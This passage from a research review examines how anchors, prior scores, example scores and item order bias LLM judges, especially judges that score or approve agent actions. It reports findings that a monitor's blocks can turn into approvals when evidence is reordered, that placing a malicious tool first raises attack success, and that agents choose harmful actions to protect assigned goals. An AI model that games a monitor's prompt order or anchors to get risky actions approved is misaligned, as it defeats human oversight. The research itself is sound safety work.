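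The best explanation is that ratings shift away from the content of earlier items but toward the verdicts given on them. This fits every row except the weak reversal in LLaMa2-70B. It also counts against streak avoidance as the cause of contrast in models, because a judge that avoided streaks would move away from earlier verdicts. Range-frequency theory fits better because it bases ratings on comparisons between the items, not on earlier verdicts.

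The evidence for this explanation is still narrow. Only one experiment measured the effects of content and verdicts separately and reported a direction for each. It used close calls on refunds and claims, and it measured the effect of facts in two models. The evidence for assimilation in lists comes from small open-weight models and from edits that put unusual scores into their answers.

No experiment here has separately varied how dangerous the earlier actions are and what risk scores they received, for example by placing the same borderline action after three destructive actions that the judge has scored either 9 or 2. It is also unclear whether a judge follows its own earlier scores more than scores it attributes to someone else. Most of the experiments used earlier items that were clearly good or clearly bad, so the effect of moderately risky ones is unknown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge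 Systems* (2026) examines the separate case of an earlier score for the same item.

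## Do example scores and earlier scores in the prompt pull the rating?

Psychologists knew of anchoring in people long before anyone tested it in language models. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little.

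Expertise does not prevent anchoring. In a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards random numbers, according to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026). In one experiment, they had produced the numbers themselves by throwing dice.

A prompt for rating risk can contain anchors in at least four places:

- Worked examples with scores. The grading prompt in *Taming Variability* (2025) has a block for them under the heading "Scoring examples (anchors)".
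- A sample value in the output format. The same prompt illustrates the format with a score of 88.6 out of 100, and a judge prompt in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) does so with a rating of 7 out of 10.
- A scored reference case, such as an ideal answer with the label "Score 5".
- A score from an earlier check, such as the risk score of 5 that stayed in the prompt in one of the Codex tests.

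The numbers at the ends of the scale can also affect the rating. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families were sensitive to the range of scores they were given, such as 2 to 4.

### An earlier score for the same text

The largest experiment on judges tested the effect of a score from an earlier check. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues imitated a system that returns rejected work for revision and then scores it again. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and generated one answer of moderate to good quality for each. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as acceptance.

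The prompt came in three versions. The first had no history, the second included a note that the answer was a revision, and the third added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The answer never changed, and the prior score contained no information about it, but the prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier evaluation. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per version at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score.

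The table compares the version with a prior score to the version with no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
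| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained a low prior score. The changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models are statistically compatible with zero. Among the Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle one least, so size alone does not explain the differences.

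The change in average score poorly predicts the number of changed decisions. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell nearly twice as much.

The effect was weakest in code review, the category closest to checking an agent's commands. Scores there changed by −0.05 points on average, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 in the other three categories. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from five texts and the judges responded to them differently. Temperature made little difference.

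Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, so they could shift downward without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score without history was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23.

### The number or the news of a rejection?

The prior score itself may not have caused these shifts, because the version that included it also contained the revision wording and an attempt number. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision wording, and 4.36 when the prior score and attempt number were added. The wording alone accounts for about a third of the drop. The rest could come from the prior score or the attempt number, and separating them would require a version with an irrelevant number in the same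 place.

Every prior score was also below the acceptance threshold, so the judge could tell from it that an earlier version had failed. A judge might mark the text down for that reason, whatever the number was. The experiment had no prior scores of 4.5 or 5, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

A low earlier risk score could help a dangerous action get through if numbers in the prompt pull ratings towards themselves. If judges instead react only to being told about a failure, a low earlier score might have no effect, though an earlier block could make them stricter.

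Two smaller tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues support different conclusions. They used the creative-writing task again with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and measured the probability GPT-4.1 gave each possible score digit. With no history, it gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With any of the four prior scores, it gave "4" nearly 100%. They describe this pattern as threshold-like because adding a history changed the rating, but the size of the prior score made no difference. This is more consistent with the model responding to the news of a rejection than with the prior score pulling the rating towards it.

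This result has limits. The researchers chose the task because its effect was strong. The averages also show that GPT-4.1 gave scores with decimals, which could have moved with the prior score while the first digit stayed at 4. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed almost no change.

In a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for every extra point in the prior score, or by about 0.8 points between a prior score of 1.0 and one of 3.9. The attempt number stayed at 2 throughout, so only the prior score changed. This is the study's clearest evidence that the size of a prior score affects the rating, though it comes from one model and one text.

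### A wrong label from an earlier classifier

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels in a real system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an earlier Llama-3-8B classifier had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then reclassified the messages.

On the 222 messages that the earlier classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time with no history and 23.0% with the revision wording. When the prompt also showed the earlier wrong label and an attempt number, accuracy fell to 11.3%. The revision wording alone did not lower accuracy, so the drop must come from the label or the attempt number, most plausibly the label.

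The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had classified 167 of these messages correctly with no history, but it now gave 17 of those 167 (10.2%) the attached wrong label. This agrees with the refund experiment, in which earlier verdicts pulled later ones towards them.

A system for reviewing actions might use the same arrangement, with a cheap model screening every action and a stronger one checking the doubtful cases. The stronger model may correct far fewer of the cheap model's mistakes if its prompt includes that model's label.

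### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the influence of an earlier score, using GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task. One prompt included a warning that prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The other required a separate analysis of the text on each criterion before scoring.

| Prompt | Average with no history | Average with a prior score | Difference | Rise per point of prior score |
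|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The prompt asking for step-by-step analysis increased the total effect and nearly doubled the influence of the number's size. The prompt containing a warning removed the influence of the number's size, but the overall drop was no smaller.

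The warning raised scores by about the same amount with or without a prior score in the prompt, so the gap remained. In prompts with a prior score, the average rose from 3.82 to 4.04, which is above the acceptance threshold, so a developer who tested only those prompts could easily mistake the warning for a success. Tests of any such remedy therefore need a condition with no anchor.

The warning worked better on the compliance labels. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on messages with a wrong label attached was 74.4%, the same as with no history, although the 95% interval for the change was −5.0 to +4.6 points. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points. On messages that the first classifier had got wrong, the old label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is the reliable remedy.

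### A score on a reference answer

Many grading prompts include an ideal answer for comparison. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied whether the score attached to that answer affects the rating. They began after noticing that adding one example of a 4-point response to their own evaluation of a financial-advice assistant changed the scores of unrelated responses.

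Five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated about 4,800 responses from two benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 to the prompt changed 35–49% of the scores. These figures count any change in score, including changes that would not cross a threshold. Relabeling the five levels with letters or Roman numerals changed 16–34% of the scores on the same benchmarks.

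Li, Dou and colleagues also tried references with scores from 1 to 4. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models then tended to give scores close to the reference's score. When the reference had a score of 5, the judges' scores did not cluster around 5, and they agreed with human ratings better than when the judges saw any other reference or none.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the reference score, because the reference text changed along with it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each lower score, so a reference with a score of 2 was also a poor answer. A fair test would show the same text with a score of 2 in one prompt and a score of 4 in another.

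Li, Dou and colleagues found that ratings moved towards the low score given to a poor reference response. Weak past cases made refund requests look stronger, so a poor reference should also make an average response look better. Any such contrast effect must have been weaker than the pull of the reference's score.

The benefit of a full-mark reference may not carry over to risk. An ideal answer to a factual question shows the judge what a correct response contains, but an example of a maximally dangerous action, such as wiping a server's disks, does not show how dangerous it is to delete "old_builds".

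### Tests that change only the number

Few experiments change only an example score and keep the rest of the judge's prompt fixed. No published test seems to have varied the sample score in an output format, although such scores are common and easy to change, for example from 7 to 3. The closest evidence is about counts.

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. One prompt gave an error count two higher than the true count, and another, otherwise identical, gave a count two lower. This four-error difference changed the number of errors the models reported as follows.

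| Model | Change in errors reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 |

The error counts reported by the GPT and Claude models shifted by 82–94% of the difference between the counts stated in the prompts. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average when the prompt gave no count, but it reported exactly the stated number every time the prompt gave the higher count. In one passage with four real errors, GPT-4o made one valid correction and then invented five more errors, bringing its total to the six stated in the prompt.

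A sample score would probably have a much smaller effect than this. The prompt stated the number as a fact about the passage and asked the model to find that many errors, so the model may have been following instructions. Yang does not claim to distinguish this from anchoring. The Gemini models' small shifts are not clear evidence of resistance, because these models reported too few errors under every prompt.

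Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list every item of some kind in a document, such as the requests in an email. Some prompts included a formal output template with a minimum number of entries, though nothing forced the models to reach it. When a document contained fewer items than the minimum, models made the list too long in 55.4% of cases, compared with 34.5% when the template had no number. Raising the minimum from three to five added 0.6 entries on average. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, such as an email's closing "Thanks, Alan".

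The same numbers had little effect on over-long lists when the template gave them as a maximum, so the models responded to what the numbers meant, not just to their presence. A sample rating of 7 is neither a minimum nor a target, so its effect could be much weaker, though a designer cannot assume it has none.

### How a number changes the answer

A judge's written score can hide anchoring, because the probabilities behind it may shift without changing the most likely answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore measured the probabilities directly in six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts mentioned a random number, asked whether the share of, say, Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than it, and then asked for an estimate. For each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo computed the model's probability and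 scaled these so that they added up to 1. If pᵢ is the probability of the answer *i*%, the model's expected estimate is

E = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

The anchoring effect is E after the high number minus E after the low one. With the numbers 10 and 65, the median effect across the six models was 7.2 percentage points. That is smaller than the 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though the questions differed. Most shifts were towards the number, but Llama-2-7B sometimes moved the other way.

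Valencia-Clavijo also tried to trace the effect to the number itself. The prompt had four fields: the scene, the comparison, the question and the number. Let v(S) be the logarithm of an answer's probability when the prompt contains only the fields in a set S. The number's contribution to that answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average of

v(S with the number) − v(S)

over all eight combinations of the other three fields. Valencia-Clavijo averaged this over the 101 answers and compared the high number with the low one.

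The two measures often disagreed. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, the higher number usually raised the estimate while its average contribution fell. The measures can disagree because the averaged contribution does not measure whether a number raises or lowers the estimate. A number that doubled the probability of all 101 answers would have a large contribution, but the estimate would stay the same once the probabilities were rescaled. The attribution results therefore do little to explain why the estimates moved, and the shift in E is better evidence of anchoring.

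Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested larger models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114." For the first kind, the strength of the effect was

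A = |median after the high anchor − median after the low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

By this measure, the wheel of fortune had an effect of 20/55, or 0.36. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if A was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant change that averaged more than 20% of the original answer.

| Model | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, irrelevant number | Anchored, all questions |
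|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The stronger models largely ignored the slot machine but still responded to a number that the question asked them to consider. An earlier risk score is more like the number in the question. The figures for irrelevant numbers may overstate anchoring, because they count any consistent change in the answer, including a change away from the number.

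Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the effect arises in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model once normally and once with corrupted input. They then repeated the corrupted run, restored the model's original internal state for one word at one layer, and measured how much of the original answer came back. Across ten questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in roughly the first half of the model's 32 layers.

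The layer result alone does not establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning can dilute it. Information from any word in the prompt has to reach the place where the model writes its answer, and once it has moved there, restoring the original word no longer helps. An effect that appears in early layers may therefore still be strong.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, but they were also among the largest. When Huang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B set out a standard for its answer and rethink before responding, the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7%. The same procedure did not help Qwen2.5-7B overall (40.0% before and 40.8% after), because it reduced anchoring on comparison questions but increased it on questions with irrelevant numbers. Asking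 only for careful thought made both models slightly worse. In the experiment on prior scores, DeepSeek-R1 also shifted, and step-by-step analysis increased GPT-4.1's shift. One possible reason is that a model that reasons can easily dismiss a number from a slot machine but may find grounds to agree with an earlier evaluation, which looks like evidence.

A model's confidence also seems to affect how easily it is anchored. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that models are easy to anchor when they have low confidence in an answer, even a right one, but can resist an anchor when they are confident in a wrong one. If this holds for risk scores, anchors would have the most influence on borderline actions such as deleting "old_builds".

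### Can examples make ratings better?

Designers add scored examples because judges use the same scale differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores rated the same essays up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. With a fixed threshold, the same essay could pass with one judge and fail with the other. Scored examples of one clearly harmless and one clearly dangerous action might show a judge where the ends of the scale are.

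In tests, adding scored examples to the prompt has improved accuracy modestly at best. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of about 1,750 requests from 1 to 10. A verdict was correct only if the best response alone received the highest score. GPT-5.4 was correct 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a scored example of a good response, and 73.8% with one of a bad response. Showing one of each was no better than showing the bad example alone in any of the five categories. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a good example from the same category as the request. The examples no longer helped once Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response.

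This test could not detect anchoring that shifts all the scores equally, which matters when a system compares scores with a threshold. All four responses to a request were scored with the same example in the prompt, so an example that lowered every score by two points would leave the winner unchanged. Each request had a different example, which GPT-5.4 itself had scored, so in a system with a threshold the decision about an action could depend on which example the program drew.

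*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a more careful choice of examples. A programme coordinator scored about three application statements at each of three levels, and the model received them as references. The paper reports that the model agreed with human raters more closely with the examples than without them. But the developers also revised the prompt until the model reproduced the coordinator's scores for these same statements, so part of the gain may come from the new wording. Reproducing scores that are already in the prompt is weak evidence that the model can rate new cases.

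As with the personality instructions, an example can make ratings steadier without making them better, so you can only tell whether it has improved the scores by comparing them with reliable human labels.

### When an anchor is information

A number in the prompt is information if it depends on the action's real risk or on what the scale means, and noise if the designer could have written a different number without any change in the facts about the action or the scale.

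| Number in the prompt | What it is evidence of | Proper effect on an action's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample value that only shows the format | nothing | none |
| Score that a person gave to a different action | the meaning of the levels | a correction if the judge was using the levels differently |
| Earlier score for the same action from another reviewer | the action's risk | a move towards it, depending on the reviewer's reliability |
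| Earlier score for a command that the agent has since changed | the old command's risk | depends on what changed |

For an earlier score of the same action, the right size of the move follows from how accurate each score is. Let *s* be the score the judge would give on its own and *a* the earlier score, with typical errors σₛ and σₐ. If the errors are independent and neither score is systematically too high or too low, the best combination weights each score by the inverse of its squared error:

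combined score = (s/σₛ² + a/σₐ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₐ²)

Suppose the judge would give deleting "old_builds" a 6 with a typical error of 1, and an earlier reviewer gave it a 3 with a typical error of 2. The combined score is (6 + 0.75) / 1.25 = 5.4. With a threshold of 6, the action should now go ahead, and changing the decision is not a mistake. If the 3 was a random number, as in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, its weight should be zero and the score should stay at 6. If the 3 came from the same model reading the same text, the two scores probably share their errors, and the earlier one should get less weight than the formula gives it.

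A judge usually can't use the prompt to tell these cases apart, and the experiments give no evidence that models weight the scores correctly. The judges in that experiment had some reason to rely on a score that looked like a real evaluation. The shifts in their ratings show that the second rating was not independent of the earlier score, but they don't show that the judges used the information in the prompt badly.

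Even an informative score can do harm if the system uses it twice. Suppose the judge sees the earlier score of 3 and correctly answers 5.4, and the program then averages the two. The result, 4.2, is too low because the earlier score affected both the judge's answer and the average. Hiding the first score from the judge avoids this, and the program can still combine the two scores afterwards with weights the designer has chosen and tested.

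Scored examples can also help correct a judge's ratings from outside the prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* recommends recalibrating a judge against a sample of essays with human scores, and finds that 30 to 100 essays remove most of the error that recalibration can remove. For risk scores, a designer could have people score a similar number of actions, compare the judge's scores with theirs, and correct the scale or the threshold without showing the judge any scores.

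## Do these effects appear when the items are actions?

No published study seems to have shuffled a list of possible actions and recorded a risk score for each. Some systems do score actions in lists. In *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a model receives batches of possible next steps in a search for links between drugs and diseases, then ranks and scores each step. Those scores measure how promising a step looks, not how much harm it could do.

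The evidence on actions is therefore indirect. Researchers have reordered the actions an agent can choose from, the tools it can call, pairs of harmful actions, and the information a judge sees about a single action.

### One action with its evidence reordered

The closest experiment, reported in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026), concerns approval of single actions. Seven judges reviewed 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in simulated customer-service conversations, and decided whether to allow each call, block it or ask the user. Each prompt presented one call, the policy and the conversation as fields of a data record, which the researchers could shuffle without changing the content. Most judges saw the original order and ten random ones, while K2-Horizon saw eight random orders and Gemini six.

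| Judge | Calls whose decision varied with order | Calls whose decision varied between identical repeats | Calls not allowed in the original order | Of these, allowed in another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 1% | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 0% | 5 | 4 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 4% | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 0% | 41 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 2% | 77 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0% | 51 | 44 |
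| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 0% | 58 | 47 |

The second column counts a call if any of the seven to eleven orders changed the decision, so its figures are higher than a flip rate between two orders. Two random orders gave different decisions on 3–47% of calls, depending on the judge. The flip rates for comments and student answers in new lists fall within this range.

The last two columns matter most for safety. The three most stable judges allowed nearly everything, and 12 of their 19 refusals became approvals in at least one other order. When refusals are rare, a small order effect can therefore reverse most of them, as expected from the earlier calculation for high thresholds.

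Bounite and Iklassov argue that the changes extend beyond borderline cases. For the three most stable judges, every call whose decision varied switched between "allow" and "block" and never received the middle answer, "ask". But a judge that rarely uses "ask" would also switch between the extremes on a borderline call. The 98 calls are not labeled with correct answers, so nobody can tell how many were clear. The result still shows that order can turn a block into an approval, which is worse than turning it into a request for confirmation.

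This experiment had no neighbouring actions or earlier scores, so it could not test for contrast or assimilation. It does show that the order of evidence within the prompt still affects ratings when actions are rated one at a time. Whoever assembles the request could exploit this by choosing the order most likely to get an action approved.

### Reordering an agent's options

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) reordered the actions but asked models to choose one instead of scoring each. In each of 100 short scenarios, in areas such as finance, healthcare and academic integrity, the model reads that three harmful actions have already been taken and picks the next action from four options. Two options are safe, such as stopping and notifying an authority, and the two unsafe options continue or escalate the harmful course.

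In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam and used it to plan their studying. The options are to tell the instructor, hand the matter to the integrity office, quietly keep using the exam, or share answers with allies.

The models answered under two instructions. One asked only for a decision, and the other also required the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The harmful history was present under both. Rodríguez Salgado then put the four actions in three new orders and reran five models, giving 300 runs for each model under each instruction. The table shows how often each model chose an unsafe action in the original order and, on average, in the new ones.

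| Model | Neutral instruction | With the request for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 0.3% | 98% → 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 96% → 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% → 47.3% | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 42.0% | 98% → 98.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% → 14.0% | 55% → 49.7% |

Gemini's fall of 28.7 points is too large to be chance. DeepSeek's fall of six points is only about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be noise. Rodríguez Salgado suggests both models have some preference for the third slot, which holds an unsafe option in the published example. The label "action_c" moved with the slot, so the preference may be for the label instead. According to the paper's summary, reordering changed unsafe rates by at most seven points, but this holds only for the runs with the request for consistency.

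Order made little difference where a model almost always chose the same kind of action, whether safe or unsafe, which fits the idea that clear choices are stable. Qwen 3.6 Flash fits this idea less well, because it chose unsafe actions about half the time when asked for consistency but still changed by only 5.3 points. However, these are net changes, and switches in opposite directions can cancel out, so at least 28.7% of Gemini's choices must have changed.

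### Why a choice does not reveal a risk score

Choices between actions, like choices between texts, are weak evidence about scores. Gemini's choices could depend on order even if its risk scores did not. Stable choices are also weak evidence of stable scores. GPT-5.5 could score an unsafe action 9 in one slot and 6 in another, which fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 7, and still always choose a safe action that it scores 1.

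Models also choose actions whose risks they can recognise. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models, all now old, on 328 risky runs from simulated environments. They used each run in three ways:

| Test | What the model did | Share passed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | judged a short description of the situation and action | over 98% |
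| Identification | judged the full record of the run | 60–88% |
| Execution | continued the run from just before the risky action | 5–26% |

On average, the models identified the risk in 78% of the full records but acted safely in only 13% of the runs. An agent's actions are therefore a poor guide to how it would score the same actions as a judge.

The gap between the first two tests matters for any experiment on risk scores. In one short description, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help and the agent "deleted the files without verifying their importance". The description states that the check was missing, which a judge reading the full record would have to notice. A study that used short descriptions would make actions look clearer than they are in practice, and would probably find fewer flips. The size of the gap is uncertain because every run was risky. A model that always answered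 "yes, this is risky" would have passed both tests, and neither measures false alarms.

The answer format can also change a model's choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put Qwen2.5-32B in 94 fictional situations where it could protect its assigned goal only by causing harm. It chose harm 37.5% of the time when it answered with a single letter, 47.8% when it described its next step in a sentence, and 73.8% when it had to call a tool. So an order effect found in tool calls may differ in size from one found in numerical scores.

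### Tools, records and products

Choices between tools show more precisely when order matters. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pick one of two tools for a request, and showed them every pair in both orders. The table gives GPT-5.4-nano's results as the share of choices that went to the tool listed first minus the share that went to the tool listed second.

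| Difference between the tools | First slot's lead |
|---|---|
| None, identical descriptions | +72 points |
| Equivalent tools | +47 points |
| Only one covers the requested region or language | 0 points |
| One has too small a numerical limit, but its description praises it | −71 points |

The first three rows support the view that order matters only when nothing else determines the choice. The last row does not, because order still had a very large effect even though one tool was objectively wrong, this time in favour of the second slot. In one of these tasks, the model had to notice that a 300 MB file exceeded a 5 MB limit. Whether a case is clear therefore depends on what the model can easily see as well as on whether a right answer exists.

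Models differ in which position they favour when choosing between tools, as they do with texts. In an exploratory part of the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in 21% of trials, while several OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 80–97%.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used lists of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. If Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to slot *i* of *K* slots, their measure of position bias is

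δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |Pₖ − 1/K|)

Position bias is measured here as the share of choices that would have to move for every slot to be chosen equally often. With five slots, it ranges from 0 to 0.8, the value for a model that always picks the same slot. Qwen3-235B had the lowest average, 0.17, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp the highest, 0.50. Position bias was usually weak when the model strongly preferred one tool in a group, and strong when it did not.

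Even frontier-scale models can follow list order almost completely when the choice makes no difference. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents a customer's list of orders or flight reservations and recorded which one they looked up first. GPT-5.6 Luna opened the first retail order in 96.7% of runs, but never opened that order first when the list was reversed and it came last. Across three models and two kinds of task, the shifts ranged from 63 to 98 percentage points. When the prompt included a plan that named the record to check first, the models followed it almost perfectly in either list order.

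The agent could read the records in any order without harm, so following the list was not a mistake there. A risk judge, by contrast, has to score every action, even when nothing in the prompt determines the score. The effect of the plan suggests that an explicit rule, such as "deleting backups scores at least 8", might make scores less dependent on order, but this is a guess until someone tests it on scores.

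Order effects also appear when options differ in several ways at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose from eight products in two rows of four, with random positions, prices and ratings. They estimated that, for two otherwise identical products in the same column, the odds of Claude Sonnet 4 choosing the upper one were about 3.4 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A correction that reduces position bias in one version of a judge could therefore increase it in the next.

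A separate experiment by Bounite and Iklassov shows the most direct safety consequence of tool order. They used Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 simulated attacks. In each, an agent has two legitimate tools and one malicious tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the malicious one. Moving that tool from last to first place raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 29.5% to 48.2%. Against this model, 84 attacks succeeded only with the malicious tool first, and nine only with it last. The success rate rose by about 6.5 percentage points for two of the other six agents and changed by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

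The benchmark's code puts the tools in an arbitrary order that depends on a random seed. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes, but its overall success rate varied by no more than five points. As with accuracy for lists of comments, the average hid most of the individual changes. The researchers traced these changes to tool order, because the outcome never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order.

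### Ranking harmful actions

Only one of these experiments asked a model directly which of two actions is more harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B all 231 pairs of 22 harms. Eighteen were actions at three levels of intended severity, from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The other four were reference outcomes, such as causing a person to lose a month's income. The model compared each pair in both orders, using five wordings of the question. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry scale of severity to the answers.

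A single scale predicted the direction of 98% of the comparisons. Reversing the order of the options or leaving out any one wording hardly changed the ranking (rank correlations of at least 0.96). This is the best evidence that a model's ratings of relative harm can stay consistent when the options are reordered.

The result is still about ranking, and each harm's place on the scale depends on comparisons with the other 21. With a correlation of 0.96 among 22 items, one item could still move seven places. The study also used only one model, and its short descriptions state the harm outright in phrases such as "without authorization" or "knowingly leaving one person to die", whereas most proposed commands contain no such wording.

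### Why actions might be less affected

Candidate actions can differ widely in severity, and a judge should be able to separate the extremes whatever order they are listed in. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the stakes of two sets of agent tasks from 1 to 10. Routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, had a median of 2, and the high-stakes tasks had a median of 9. A list effect of one point would rarely lead a judge to confuse the two sets.

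A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose an action's score varies randomly from list to list and is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the average is *d* points from the threshold, the score falls on its usual side with probability *p* = Φ(*d*/0.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The flip rate between two lists is again 2*p*(1 − *p*).

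| Average score's distance from the threshold | Flip rate between two lists |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 27% |
| 1 point | 4.4% |
| 2 points | under 0.01% |

If 80% of an agent's actions were at least two points from the threshold, 10% were one point away and 10% were half a point away, the overall flip rate would be 3.1%. The actions half a point away would account for 86% of the flips. This low overall rate resembles the one for star ratings.

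The candidates also share a goal and a starting state, which the prompt can describe once in detail. The judge does not have to infer a new context for every item, as it does with a list of unrelated comments. If missing context causes part of the instability, describing the shared context should reduce it.

### Why they might be just as affected

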